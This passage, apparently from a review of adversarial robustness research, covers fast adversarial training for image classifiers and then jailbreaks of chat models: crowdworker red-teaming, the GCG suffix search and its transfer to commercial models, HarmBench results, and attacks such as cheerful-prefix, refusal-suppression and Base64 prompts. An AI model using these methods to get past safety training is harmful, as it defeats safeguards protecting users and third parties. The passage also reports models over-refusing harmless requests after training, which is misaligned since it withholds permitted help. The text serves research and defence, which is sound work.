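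Wong and colleagues instead proposed that random starts help by exposing the network to more varied changes. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports a test of this idea with a modified form of ten-step PGD training. The modified form reached 50.6% accuracy under attack, against 50.5% for the standard form, which suggests that variety is not essential.

In their best-known result, Wong and colleagues reached 45% accuracy under PGD after six minutes of training, whereas the original PGD code took 4,966 minutes on their hardware. Most of that saving came from a different network, a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which together cut seven-step PGD training to 17 minutes. Switching to FGSM saved another 11 minutes. One pass through the data took 105 seconds with seven attack steps and 25 seconds with one, close to the ratio of 8 to 2 that the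 k + 1 rule predicts.

One-step training with FGSM can produce real robustness. Two small MNIST networks were tested with an exact mathematical method that checks whether any change of up to 0.1 could cause an error. The FGSM-trained network was provably safe on 96.8% of digits and the PGD-trained one on 96.7%. But on CIFAR-10, PGD training still gave the more robust network when both methods used the same speed-ups.

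### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also fail suddenly, with accuracy under PGD rising for a while and then dropping to zero, even on the training pictures, while clean accuracy stays high. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. It can happen when the step is too long, training makes too many passes through the data or the schedule of weight updates is unsuitable. They suggested running PGD on a few training pictures from time to time and stopping when accuracy collapses. With this check, a network trained without random starts kept 38.9% accuracy under PGD, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training had ended early.

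A random start makes the collapse less likely but does not prevent it. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports that random starts fail when the attacker is allowed to make larger changes.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) removed the random start from one-step training but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network recovered each time and ended up robust, whereas ordinary fast training collapsed for good after about 15,000 batches. This suggests that one-step training lacks a strong search to check the network and correct it when necessary. A developer who adds one can use a weak search for most of the training.

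Later methods choose better starting points or penalise the network when its gradients at the clean and attacked pictures differ too much. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews several of these methods and concludes that they do not adequately explain why the collapse happens. Papers on new fast methods, including *SORA* (2026), still routinely test for the collapse.

### The loss of clean accuracy

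Faster training did not solve the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. PGD training had lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by about eight points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, Shafahi and colleagues measured a fall from 78.8% to 59.9%.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, and proved that it is for a simple artificial task in which a classifier must predict whether a label is +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The many weak features, say 10,000, each equal 0.03 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

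Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but the noise mostly cancels when a classifier averages them. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its expected value of 0.03 is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 moves the expected value to −0.03, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The same attack barely affects the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without it.

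No classifier can combine the two advantages. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of them, and even if all the classifier's mistakes fall there, it must get at least four-fifths of that group right by overruling the strong feature. Now take an input whose strong feature is right, and let the attacker reverse its weak features. It looks just like an ordinary input with the opposite label and a wrong strong feature. The classifier will again overrule the strong feature at least four-fifths of the time, and now this is a mistake. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most

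0.2 × 95% = 19%.

In the artificial task, a small change can make one class look like the other, so more training data would not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Photographs may not have this structure. If photographs of different classes are always too far apart for an attacker to bridge the gap, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist, and the difficulty is finding it. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues on this basis that the trade-off is not inevitable.

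A shortage of data is the main rival explanation. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved for another simple task that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training method or type of model. In that task, according to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), a linear classifier needs a constant number of examples to do well on ordinary inputs. To do equally well under attack, it needs a number that grows with the square root of d, the count of numbers in each input. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55.

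Tsipras and colleagues also varied the amount of real training data. Adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it when they used the full datasets. This seems to count against the data explanation, though not conclusively, since even the full datasets may be much too small for robust learning.

Later results suggest that much of the original loss of accuracy came from a lack of data and model capacity. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a much larger network on 500 million pictures, most of them made by an image generator, whereas CIFAR-10's own training set has 50,000. Their network reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network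 in 2017. Such large gains in both measures show that accuracy and robustness are not always in direct conflict.

But the gap has not closed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with classifiers that had no adversarial training. The table covers the models trained against attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount. It shows their average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, first compared with an undefended network of the same or a similar design, then with the best undefended classifier.

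| Dataset and limit | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack | Loss against similar network | Loss against best classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, limit 8 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100, limit 8 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, limit 4 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The comparison with a similar network better measures how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, because the best undefended classifiers also have better designs. For CIFAR, this comparison is only approximate, because Bunzel often found no published accuracy for the exact design and used a related one. With exact matches only, the average loss is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

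### Attacks outside the trained set

All these figures for accuracy under attack come from attacks that make the kind of change used in training. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested attackers who can choose the kind of change. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD and a limit of 4 on the change to each pixel (an L∞ limit). It had 71.0% accuracy under attacks of that kind.

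When the attacker could choose, for each picture, between an L∞ change and an L1 change, accuracy fell to 16.4%. An L1 limit restricts the total change across all pixels, so it permits large changes to a few of them. When the alternative to the L∞ change was to rotate the picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels, accuracy fell to 8.7%.

The artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues shows how the two protections can conflict. Reversing the strong feature from +1 to −1 takes a total change of only 2, which a small L1 limit allows. Moving all 10,000 weak features by 0.06 takes a total change of 600, but an L∞ limit of only 0.06 allows it. A classifier that relies on the strong feature is therefore vulnerable to L1 attacks, and one that relies on the weak features to L∞ attacks. Tramèr and Boneh proved that on this task no classifier can do better than guessing when its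 accuracy is averaged over the two attacks.

On photographs the conflict was much milder. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on whichever attack raised the loss most for each picture. One had 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose between L∞ and L1 changes, and another had 65.7% when the choice was between an L∞ change and a rotation with shifting. The second network's accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation with a smaller L∞ change, because training on each kind of attack separately had not covered mixtures of them.

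Covering more attacks also takes more computation, because every update has to run a search for each kind. With two ten-step attacks, an update needs about 21 gradient calculations instead of one. Even then the searches can fail, because multi-step training can cause gradient masking too. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on multi-step attacks of three kinds, and it appeared robust until they used attacks that need no gradients, which reduced its accuracy to about 50%. Like Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, it had learned brightness thresholds, which hid the gradients that the L1 and L2 searches needed.

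#### Fog, snow and other unforeseen changes

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) examined image changes that a developer might never have thought of. They trained 48 networks against eight kinds of attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They scored the networks trained on L∞ or L2 changes (L2 limits the overall distance from the original picture) against six other kinds, including warping, fog, snow and distortions in JPEG compression. A search optimised each attack, for example by choosing where fog would do the most damage. A score of 100 meant that a network did as well as networks trained specifically on that attack.

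An undefended network scored 14.0 on average across the six other attacks. L∞ training with a limit of 4 raised this to 42.3, so the protection extended to some unfamiliar changes. Increasing the limit to 32 raised the score on L∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average on the other six to 31.8. A developer who tested only with L∞ attacks would have chosen the network that did worse on average against the other six.

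L2 training did better, scoring 50.7 at best. Training on both L∞ and L2 took twice as much computing and scored 50.9. AugMix, a method that mixes random distortions into training without any search, raised one network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 with no loss of clean accuracy. Adversarial training gave much more protection than random distortion, even against attacks it had not included, but much less than training on the attack used in the test.

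*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) repeated this kind of test on a larger scale, with 16 defended models and nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but every model did worse than random guessing when judged by its worst result among the 180 attacks. This standard is severe because a single weakness decides the result.

Because developers can't anticipate every attack, *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) proposes retraining the model as new ones appear. The model remains exposed to each new attack until developers learn about it.

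### How robust the best classifiers are

Most researchers compare classifiers on *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard that tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods. AutoAttack searches for new changes to the images for each model, so it is a much stronger test than a set of saved pictures. It does not adapt its methods to a particular defence, although the leaderboard also accepts results from attacks that do.

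The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. The attack can change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, which people barely notice. CIFAR-10 has only small pictures in ten classes, and this result came seven years after PGD training appeared. The models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier. Progress had already slowed by then, with the record rising from 71.1% to 73.7% and then to 75.3%.

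Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether more computing would solve the problem. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. Larger networks shrink the first term and more data shrinks the second, but neither affects E. The fitted curve levels off at about 90% accuracy under attack. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips of the time. All the experiments together used a little over 10^22 operations.

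Such a long extrapolation can't be precise, and it assumes that training methods don't improve. But it does show that scaling up the 2024 methods was not a practical way to close the gap.

The 90% limit may be partly a fault in the test. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. Their average accuracy over the whole test was 90.5%, assuming that people would get all the other pictures right. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had removed the original object or made it look like something else, so the network's "wrong" answer may be a fair description of the picture. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rose from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. The human figures come from only three people, and they are generous because the attacks had targeted the network. Even so, most of the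 network's failures were on pictures that people could still recognise.

### Why developers rarely used these defences

Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced GCG, the token search against language models, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They wrote that the best defences for image classifiers were "almost never used in practice" because they needed too much computing, reduced accuracy on clean images and covered only narrowly defined attacks.

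For moderate robustness, training time is a weaker objection to adversarial training than it was, since free and one-step training removed most of the extra computation. The objection still applies to the strongest models. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on hundreds of millions of images and used ten-step attacks, which made each update take about nine times as much computation. Accuracy on clean images has improved, but the ten most robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison still averaged 13 points below the best undefended classifier. The narrow range of attacks covered has changed least, as the results from Dai and colleagues show.

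How many companies use these defences is harder to establish. Zou and colleagues cited no survey of deployed systems, and serious drawbacks alone do not prove that no company uses them. In 2026, Bunzel still treats adoption as an open business decision, arguing that a company might accept a two-point loss of accuracy as insurance but find a ten-point loss unusable.

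## 2022 to 2023: Language models trained on human-written attacks meet optimised suffixes

Image classifier researchers had used gradients to find attacks from the start, but chat model developers mostly relied on people. In 2022 they hired workers to attack a model in conversation, then trained on the attacks the workers found. People were the obvious attackers to prepare for, because no program could reliably get past a chat model's safety training until Zou and colleagues published GCG in July 2023.

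### Red-teaming by crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic asked 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make an AI assistant say harmful things. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, most of them conversations of one to four turns. After each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a preference model that gives harmful replies a low score.

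The workers attacked four types of assistant, each in three sizes. The first and simplest was a language model with a single example conversation in its prompt. The second had 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in its prompt. The third wrote 16 replies to each message and showed only the two that the preference model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning to write replies that the preference model rated highly.

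Filtering 16 replies down to two gave the best protection, though partly because the replies it kept tended to be evasive. Reinforcement learning worked better in larger models. At the largest size, 52 billion weights, the assistant trained with it matched the filtered assistant on the preference model's scores. Those scores overstate how well both assistants did, because the same preference model had shaped their replies.

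The 14 examples made almost no difference. This surprised the researchers, because the same examples had reduced harmful output in their earlier tests on a fixed list of prompts. They suggested that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than a person in a conversation.

The preference model learned only from attacks on the assistant prompted with 14 examples. Anthropic therefore trained its safer assistants on attacks that people had aimed at a different model, and had people attack the safer assistants only after that training.

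The data also had gaps. About 50 workers wrote 80% of the attacks, and some workers saved time by reusing one template with different words. None of the attacks asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on Python. Anthropic's staff found that role-play attacks worked on the assistant trained with reinforcement learning, but the crowdworkers had not tried them.

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately left out attacks found by automated search. Earlier researchers had used such searches to make language-processing models fail, but the inputs often looked like gibberish. The team regarded these attacks as "a different kind of attack" from the ones it was studying.

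### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Earlier in 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had tried adversarial training on a task where a single failure would count as a catastrophe. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) kept the task simple so that ordinary people could recognise the failures. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury to a character, and blocked it if the score was too high. The researchers wanted the classifier never to let an injury through.

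They started with a classifier trained on 166,210 labelled extracts from fan fiction. They then attacked it in three rounds, adding the new examples to the training data each time:

- In the first round, contractors wrote stories by hand while watching the classifier's score. They submitted a story when they thought it contained an injury and the classifier rated it as safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
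- In the second round, OpenAI's GPT-3 model paraphrased the handwritten stories, and the researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier still rated as safe.
- In the third round, contractors rewrote stories with an editing tool, which gave another 4,904 examples. The tool used the gradient to highlight the words that most affected the score. It also suggested replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score.

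The third round used a search loop in which a tool proposed and scored changes to a story, while a contractor chose among them and made sure the story still contained an injury. The project needed people for this because no program could reliably judge whether a character had been hurt. People found it hard too, and labellers who checked the stories found an injury in only 46% of the handwritten examples and 62% of the tool-assisted ones.

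Ziegler and colleagues measured the gain by timing how long contractors took to find a new failure. The table gives the average in minutes.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before adversarial training | 20 | 13 |
| After all three rounds | 44 | 26 |

Training roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to find a failure, with or without the tool. This improvement still fell far short of the goal. At 26 minutes per failure, one contractor could find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, down from about 37.

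An average-case test could not detect this improvement. On 100,033 ordinary extracts, 2,447 of which contained an injury, the original classifier missed two injuries and the versions trained on attacks missed two or three. All the classifiers blocked about a quarter of the harmless sentences. That was tolerable because the story model could write another sentence and human raters found no loss of quality, but a chat assistant that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be close to useless.

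The remaining failures seemed milder. The worst in a sample of ten from the original classifier involved a character losing a hand, while the worst in a sample from the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died. But only one researcher rated them, and when members of the research team used the tool to attack the final classifier themselves, they found more direct injuries. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from the contractors' habit of writing borderline cases.

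Stories that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones almost as often, which suggests that the three rounds left old weaknesses in place without creating many new ones. That is better than the result of one-step training on images, which made classifiers look robust by weakening the attack. But PGD training attacks the current network at every update, whereas Redwood's contractors attacked only a few successive classifiers. They also searched slowly, and the team tried and failed to train a language model to replace them.

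### Attacks too weak to test a chat model

By mid-2023 researchers had several programs that could search for text attacks, but they mostly failed against chat models. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) investigated whether safety training had made the models robust or the searches were too weak to find the models' faults.

They first ran two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA, on open models. Each search could add 30 tokens to the user's message and had to make the model output a particular toxic word or phrase. When the added tokens came after the question, ARCA succeeded 61% of the time against a chat model based on Meta's LLaMA that had no safety training. Against Vicuna, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to avoid toxic replies, it succeeded only 8% of the time. GBDA's success rates against the same two models were 10% and 1%. On these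 figures alone, safety training looked like an effective defence.

The team then tested the searches on problems known to have solutions. Using GPT-2, a small older model, they placed up to a million different token sequences in front of passages from Wikipedia. For some passages, almost every sequence led to the same next word, but a few led to something else. The team picked one of these rare continuations as the target, so they knew that at least one sequence would produce it, and then ran ARCA and GBDA on the same problem.

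ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA solved 3.1%. Given ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5% respectively. Because these searches usually miss solutions known to exist, their failure to find an attack doesn't show that a model is robust. GPT-2 should also have been easier to attack than a safety-trained chat model.

There was also evidence that harmful inputs existed. Carlini and colleagues attacked chat models that accept pictures as well as text, using PGD to adjust the pixels. The attack made every model they tried produce the chosen toxic output in 100% of cases. These systems convert a picture into vectors and feed them to the language model alongside the embeddings of the text. The result therefore showed that some vectors could make a safety-trained model misbehave, but not that any sequence of real tokens could. The team conjectured that a better text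 search would find such a sequence. Carlini and his co-author Nasr were also on the team that published GCG a month later.

### How GCG finds a suffix

GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a string of tokens that usually looks like nonsense. It searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply with an agreeing phrase. A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a reply that opens by agreeing will often continue with the harmful content. Zou and colleagues also had the phrase restate the request, because otherwise the search might find a suffix that makes the model agree to something else.

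Let *s* be the suffix and *t* the agreeing phrase. The search tries to minimise the loss

L(s) = −log p(t | request, s),

where p is the probability that the model will write the whole phrase. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated after the tokens before it.

The loss can show progress before the reply visibly changes. Suppose the model gives the agreeing phrase a probability of one in a million, and a change to the suffix raises it to one in a thousand. The model will still almost always refuse, so a person reading its replies would see no reason to keep the change. But the loss has fallen from 13.8 to 6.9, so the program can keep the change and try to improve on it.

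With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 suffixes of 20 tokens, far too many to try them all. Even changing one token at a time gives 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 options at each step. GCG uses the gradient to estimate how much each replacement would lower the loss, and shortlists the most promising ones for every position. It then runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist, measures the actual loss, keeps the best replacement and starts again with a new gradient.

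The gradient gives only a rough estimate of how replacing a token will change the loss, because the slope at the current token may not hold all the way to a different one. FGSM relies on the same approximation for pixels, but it changes each pixel only slightly, whereas replacing a token is a large jump. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then keeps the one with the lowest measured loss.

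Most of these ideas were already in use. AutoPrompt, a search method from 2020, also used the gradient to shortlist replacements and then tested them, but at each step it considered replacements at only one position, chosen in advance, whereas GCG considers every position. The table compares the two methods with the same number of tests per step. "Exact text" means the model had to reproduce a given harmful string word for word. In the other rows, an attack succeeded if the model made a reasonable attempt at the harmful task.

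| Target and task | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vicuna 7B, exact text | 25% | 88% |
| Vicuna 7B, a new suffix for each request | 95% | 99% |
| Vicuna 7B, one suffix for 100 unseen requests | 98% | 98% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, exact text | 3% | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, a new suffix for each request | 45% | 56% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, one suffix for 100 unseen requests | 35% | 84% |

The best-known result is GCG's success on 99 of 100 harmful requests to Vicuna, a fairly easy target against which AutoPrompt did almost as well. Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT and similar services, so it had learned to refuse from those services' replies. The methods' results differ much more on Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained on attacks written by its own annotators.

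The last row of the table also shows that a failed search does not prove a request safe. Zou and colleagues made that suffix by optimising a single string on 25 requests at once, then tested it on 100 others. It worked on 84% of them, whereas separate searches for individual requests worked only 56% of the time. The two tests used different requests, but the gap is large enough to suggest many of the separate searches missed a suffix that would have worked.

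A suffix that works on new requests can be shared and reused like a human-written template, so developers can collect it and train against it too.

#### Transfer to commercial models

GCG needs gradients, so it can't run directly on a model whose weights are secret. Zou and colleagues instead optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open models, and added them to 388 harmful requests sent to commercial models. In the table's last column, a request counts as successful if any of several suffixes worked, including a longer one made by joining three.

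| Model | Plain request | Best short suffix | Any suffix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

For PaLM-2, the team checked eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful, so the figures somewhat favour the attacker.

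Claude 2 resisted almost every attempt, while Claude 1 complied with nearly half the requests. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5. The researchers acknowledged that this trend counted against their prediction that automated attacks would keep working on newer models.

Zou and colleagues doubted that the figures gave a fair ranking. Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, and attacks on image classifiers transfer especially well between a model and a copy trained on its outputs. An attack made on Vicuna therefore had an advantage against OpenAI's models. The team also made a suffix on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs, and it transferred better than the alternatives they compared it with. But that result is an average over several black-box models, so it does not show how much of the gain was against Claude. They also suspected that Claude's chat interface had a filter that blocked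 some requests before they reached the model. The 2.1% figure shows that suffixes made on other models seldom worked on Claude 2, but it does not measure how Claude 2 would have fared if the attacker had been able to run the search on Claude 2's weights.

#### Training for "natural" attacks

Zou and colleagues wrote that most alignment training had focused on robustness to "natural" attacks, in which a person tries to trick the model. They thought this made sense because most real attacks were of that kind, but they suspected that faster automated attacks would make much of the training insufficient.

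They also gave a reason why nobody had built such an attack sooner. Earlier work on text had mostly aimed to fool classifiers, such as programs that decide whether a film review is positive. An attacker must keep the review's meaning intact, or the classifier's new answer may be correct, so researchers had little interest in adding a string of nonsense. With a chat model, the attacker only needs a harmful reply, and the input can look like anything.

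### Llama 2 Chat under both kinds of attack

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest comparison between human-written and optimised attacks. It ran the same set of attacks on many models and graded every reply in the same way. Its grader, a fine-tuned language model, agreed with human labels 93% of the time. The method used with the GCG paper's benchmark mainly looked for refusals and agreed with human labels 70% of the time.

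Llama 2 Chat is the most useful model in the comparison because it had clearly learned to refuse. Vicuna 7B is a good contrast because the tested version started from the same Llama 2 base model but was fine-tuned differently. The table gives attack success rates from *HarmBench* on 400 harmful requests.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain request | 24.3% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
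| Human-written templates | 39.0% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| GBDA, an earlier token search | 19.0% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| AutoDAN, a search that starts from human templates | 66.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| GCG, shared suffix | 60.8% | 19.7% | 16.4% | 22.1% |
| GCG, new suffix for each request | 65.5% | 32.5% | 30.0% | 37.5% |

The human-written templates worked no better against Llama 2 Chat than asking directly. GCG succeeded on about a third of the requests, and the largest model was no safer than the smallest.

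A quarter of the 400 requests asked for copyrighted text, and an attack on these counted as a success only if the model reproduced that text. This lowers all the averages. On the 200 ordinary harmful requests, the templates succeeded at most 0.6% of the time on any of the three Llama 2 models, while GCG succeeded 28% to 36% of the time. GCG did best on the 100 requests that came with background material, such as a document the model had to use. On these, it succeeded 58% of the time against the two smaller models and 68% against the largest, compared with 2.8% to 6.5% for the templates.

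The comparison somewhat favours GCG over the human attackers. The template figure is an average over attempts. For the smallest model, it was 0.1% on the 200 ordinary requests, which is less than one request, so the researchers must have tried several templates on each. An attacker who needs only one success could try every template and would do better than the average. GCG also had access to the model's weights and ran a separate search for every request, while the templates stayed fixed.

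Testing the shared suffix on the 70-billion-weight model removes most of this advantage. Mazeika and colleagues made the suffix by running GCG on the two smaller Llama 2 models and two versions of Vicuna. The search never used the largest model, so the suffix was a fixed string, like the human templates. It succeeded 22.1% of the time, ten times as often as the templates. Some of the advantage remained, because the smaller Llama 2 models had been through similar safety training.

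AutoDAN's results suggest that the starting point of a search matters too. AutoDAN repeatedly mutates and recombines human-written jailbreaks. Against Vicuna it did as well as GCG, so it was not a weak search in general. Against Llama 2 Chat it did no better than a plain request, while GCG succeeded about a third of the time. One explanation is that safety training protected the model against human-written attacks and their close variants, but left it vulnerable to inputs that resemble them less. However, the two programs differ in other ways, and AutoDAN might just be worse at finding attacks on a well-defended model.

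Safety training gave some protection against GCG. Human templates succeeded 39.0% of the time against Vicuna 7B and 0.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a 98% reduction. GCG's success rate fell by half, from 65.5% to 32.5%. The models also differed in other ways, so these figures are only a rough estimate of the effect of Meta's safety training. Still, they fit the idea that training on human attacks gives some protection against optimised attacks, but much less than against other human attacks.

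A developer who tested Llama 2 Chat only with GBDA would have measured a success rate of about 2% and might have concluded that the model resisted optimised attacks.

### Mixing human attacks into training

Llama 2 Chat was a finished product, so nobody could compare it with an otherwise identical model trained without the human-written attacks. Two months after GCG appeared, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues made such a comparison in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). They wanted to adapt adversarial training from image classifiers, but finding a single GCG suffix could take hours, so they used human-written attacks from the dataset that Ganguli and colleagues had released.

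They fine-tuned the original 7-billion-weight LLaMA model on Alpaca, a collection of mostly harmless instructions and answers. In one version, they drew a fifth of the training examples from the human attacks and paired each with a stock refusal. In another, they trained on Alpaca alone, then on the mixture for 500 steps. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests, with and without a GCG suffix.

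| Training | Plain request | With GCG suffix |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alpaca only | 95% | 96% |
| Alpaca mixed with human attacks | 94% | 96% |
| Alpaca, then 500 steps of the mixture | 89% | 95% |

This result is weak evidence that training on human-written attacks fails, because the models had barely learned to refuse. They complied with 89% to 94% of harmful requests that had no suffix, so adding one could hardly raise their compliance rate. Llama 2 Chat, in the later tests, complied with 3% or less of such requests.

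Only the last row gives any sign of the suffix's effect on refusals. The model in that row refused 11% of the plain requests and 5% of those with the suffix, so the suffix roughly halved a very small number of refusals.

Jain and colleagues also tried a stronger form of training that taught the stock refusal and pushed the model away from the harmful answers recorded in the dataset. The model began repeating words such as "cannot" in reply to most instructions. When the researchers reduced the share of human attacks to 10% and then 5%, it repeated a single token over and over, so they did not report its robustness. When they trained only on harmful prompts, the model soon refused harmless requests as well.

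The attack in this experiment was also weaker than it could have been. The suffix came from a search on Vicuna and Guanaco, and the paper describes no new search against the models trained on human attacks. This made little difference to the results because compliance was already so high. It would matter a lot in a test of a model that had learned to refuse, where a low success rate might mean only that the suffix had failed to transfer.

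## 2023 to 2025: Explanations of why refusal training did not generalise

Llama 2 Chat refused nearly every human-written template in the *HarmBench* tests, yet GCG succeeded on about a third of the requests. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers proposed that failures like this stem from the goals of training, the first few words of the reply, the model's internal calculations or the range of the training data. These explanations overlap, and each leaves some failures unexplained.

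### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes, the first of which they call competing objectives. A chat model learns to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. In one of their attacks, the user asks the model to begin its reply to a harmful request with a cheerful, harmless-looking phrase. Training penalises the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it writes the phrase. Refusals rarely follow such a phrase in ordinary text, so the model then tends to answer the request.

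The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can gain abilities that safety training does not address. One example is reading Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn to read it from internet text, but safety training probably included few, if any, harmful requests written in it.

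Wei and colleagues tried 30 prompting methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their 32 harmful requests came from red-teaming that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to guide safety training. They labelled the replies by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality.

One test of competing objectives changed the wording of an attack while keeping its form. Telling GPT-4 to open its reply cheerfully worked on 22% of the requests, while telling it to open with a neutral greeting worked on 6%. Rules that forbade the usual wording of a refusal worked on 25%, and the same rules reversed worked on none. There were only 32 requests, so the first comparison is seven successes against two, and the evidence is suggestive at best.

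The Base64 results fit the second cause. An attack that used Base64 for both the request and the reply succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4, 38% on Claude v1.3 and 3% on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 91% of replies were unclear, mostly because the model couldn't follow the encoded request. The more capable models were therefore more vulnerable to this attack. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem, because each new ability gives safety training something else to cover. They argued that safety mechanisms need to be as capable as the model they protect, since a filter that can't read Base64 can't recognise a harmful request written in it.

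In their view, larger models would not remove competing objectives either. The reinforcement learning method behind OpenAI's early chat models penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point and rewards it for predicting ordinary text, so the trade-off between safety and these older goals is part of the training objective.

Combinations of simple attacks worked best. On 317 further requests that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused when asked directly, the best combination succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 89% on Claude. On the original 32 requests, at least one attack worked for every request on every model. Wei and colleagues call this test adaptive, but they chose from a fixed set of 28 attacks and ran no search against the models.

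Every role-play attack on Claude v1.3 failed, probably because Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play. It even refused a harmless request inside a role-play template. Other kinds of attack still worked, much as the linear classifier in the earlier example could learn to resist 100 stored changes but be fooled by a new one.

The two causes are broad enough to fit almost any attack once it has succeeded. Both fit a GCG suffix, for example, which pushes the model to begin its reply by agreeing and looks unlike anything in the safety data. But neither can be used to predict which inputs will succeed. Wei and colleagues could also confirm their account only indirectly, because the companies kept their training data secret.

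### Refusal in the first few tokens

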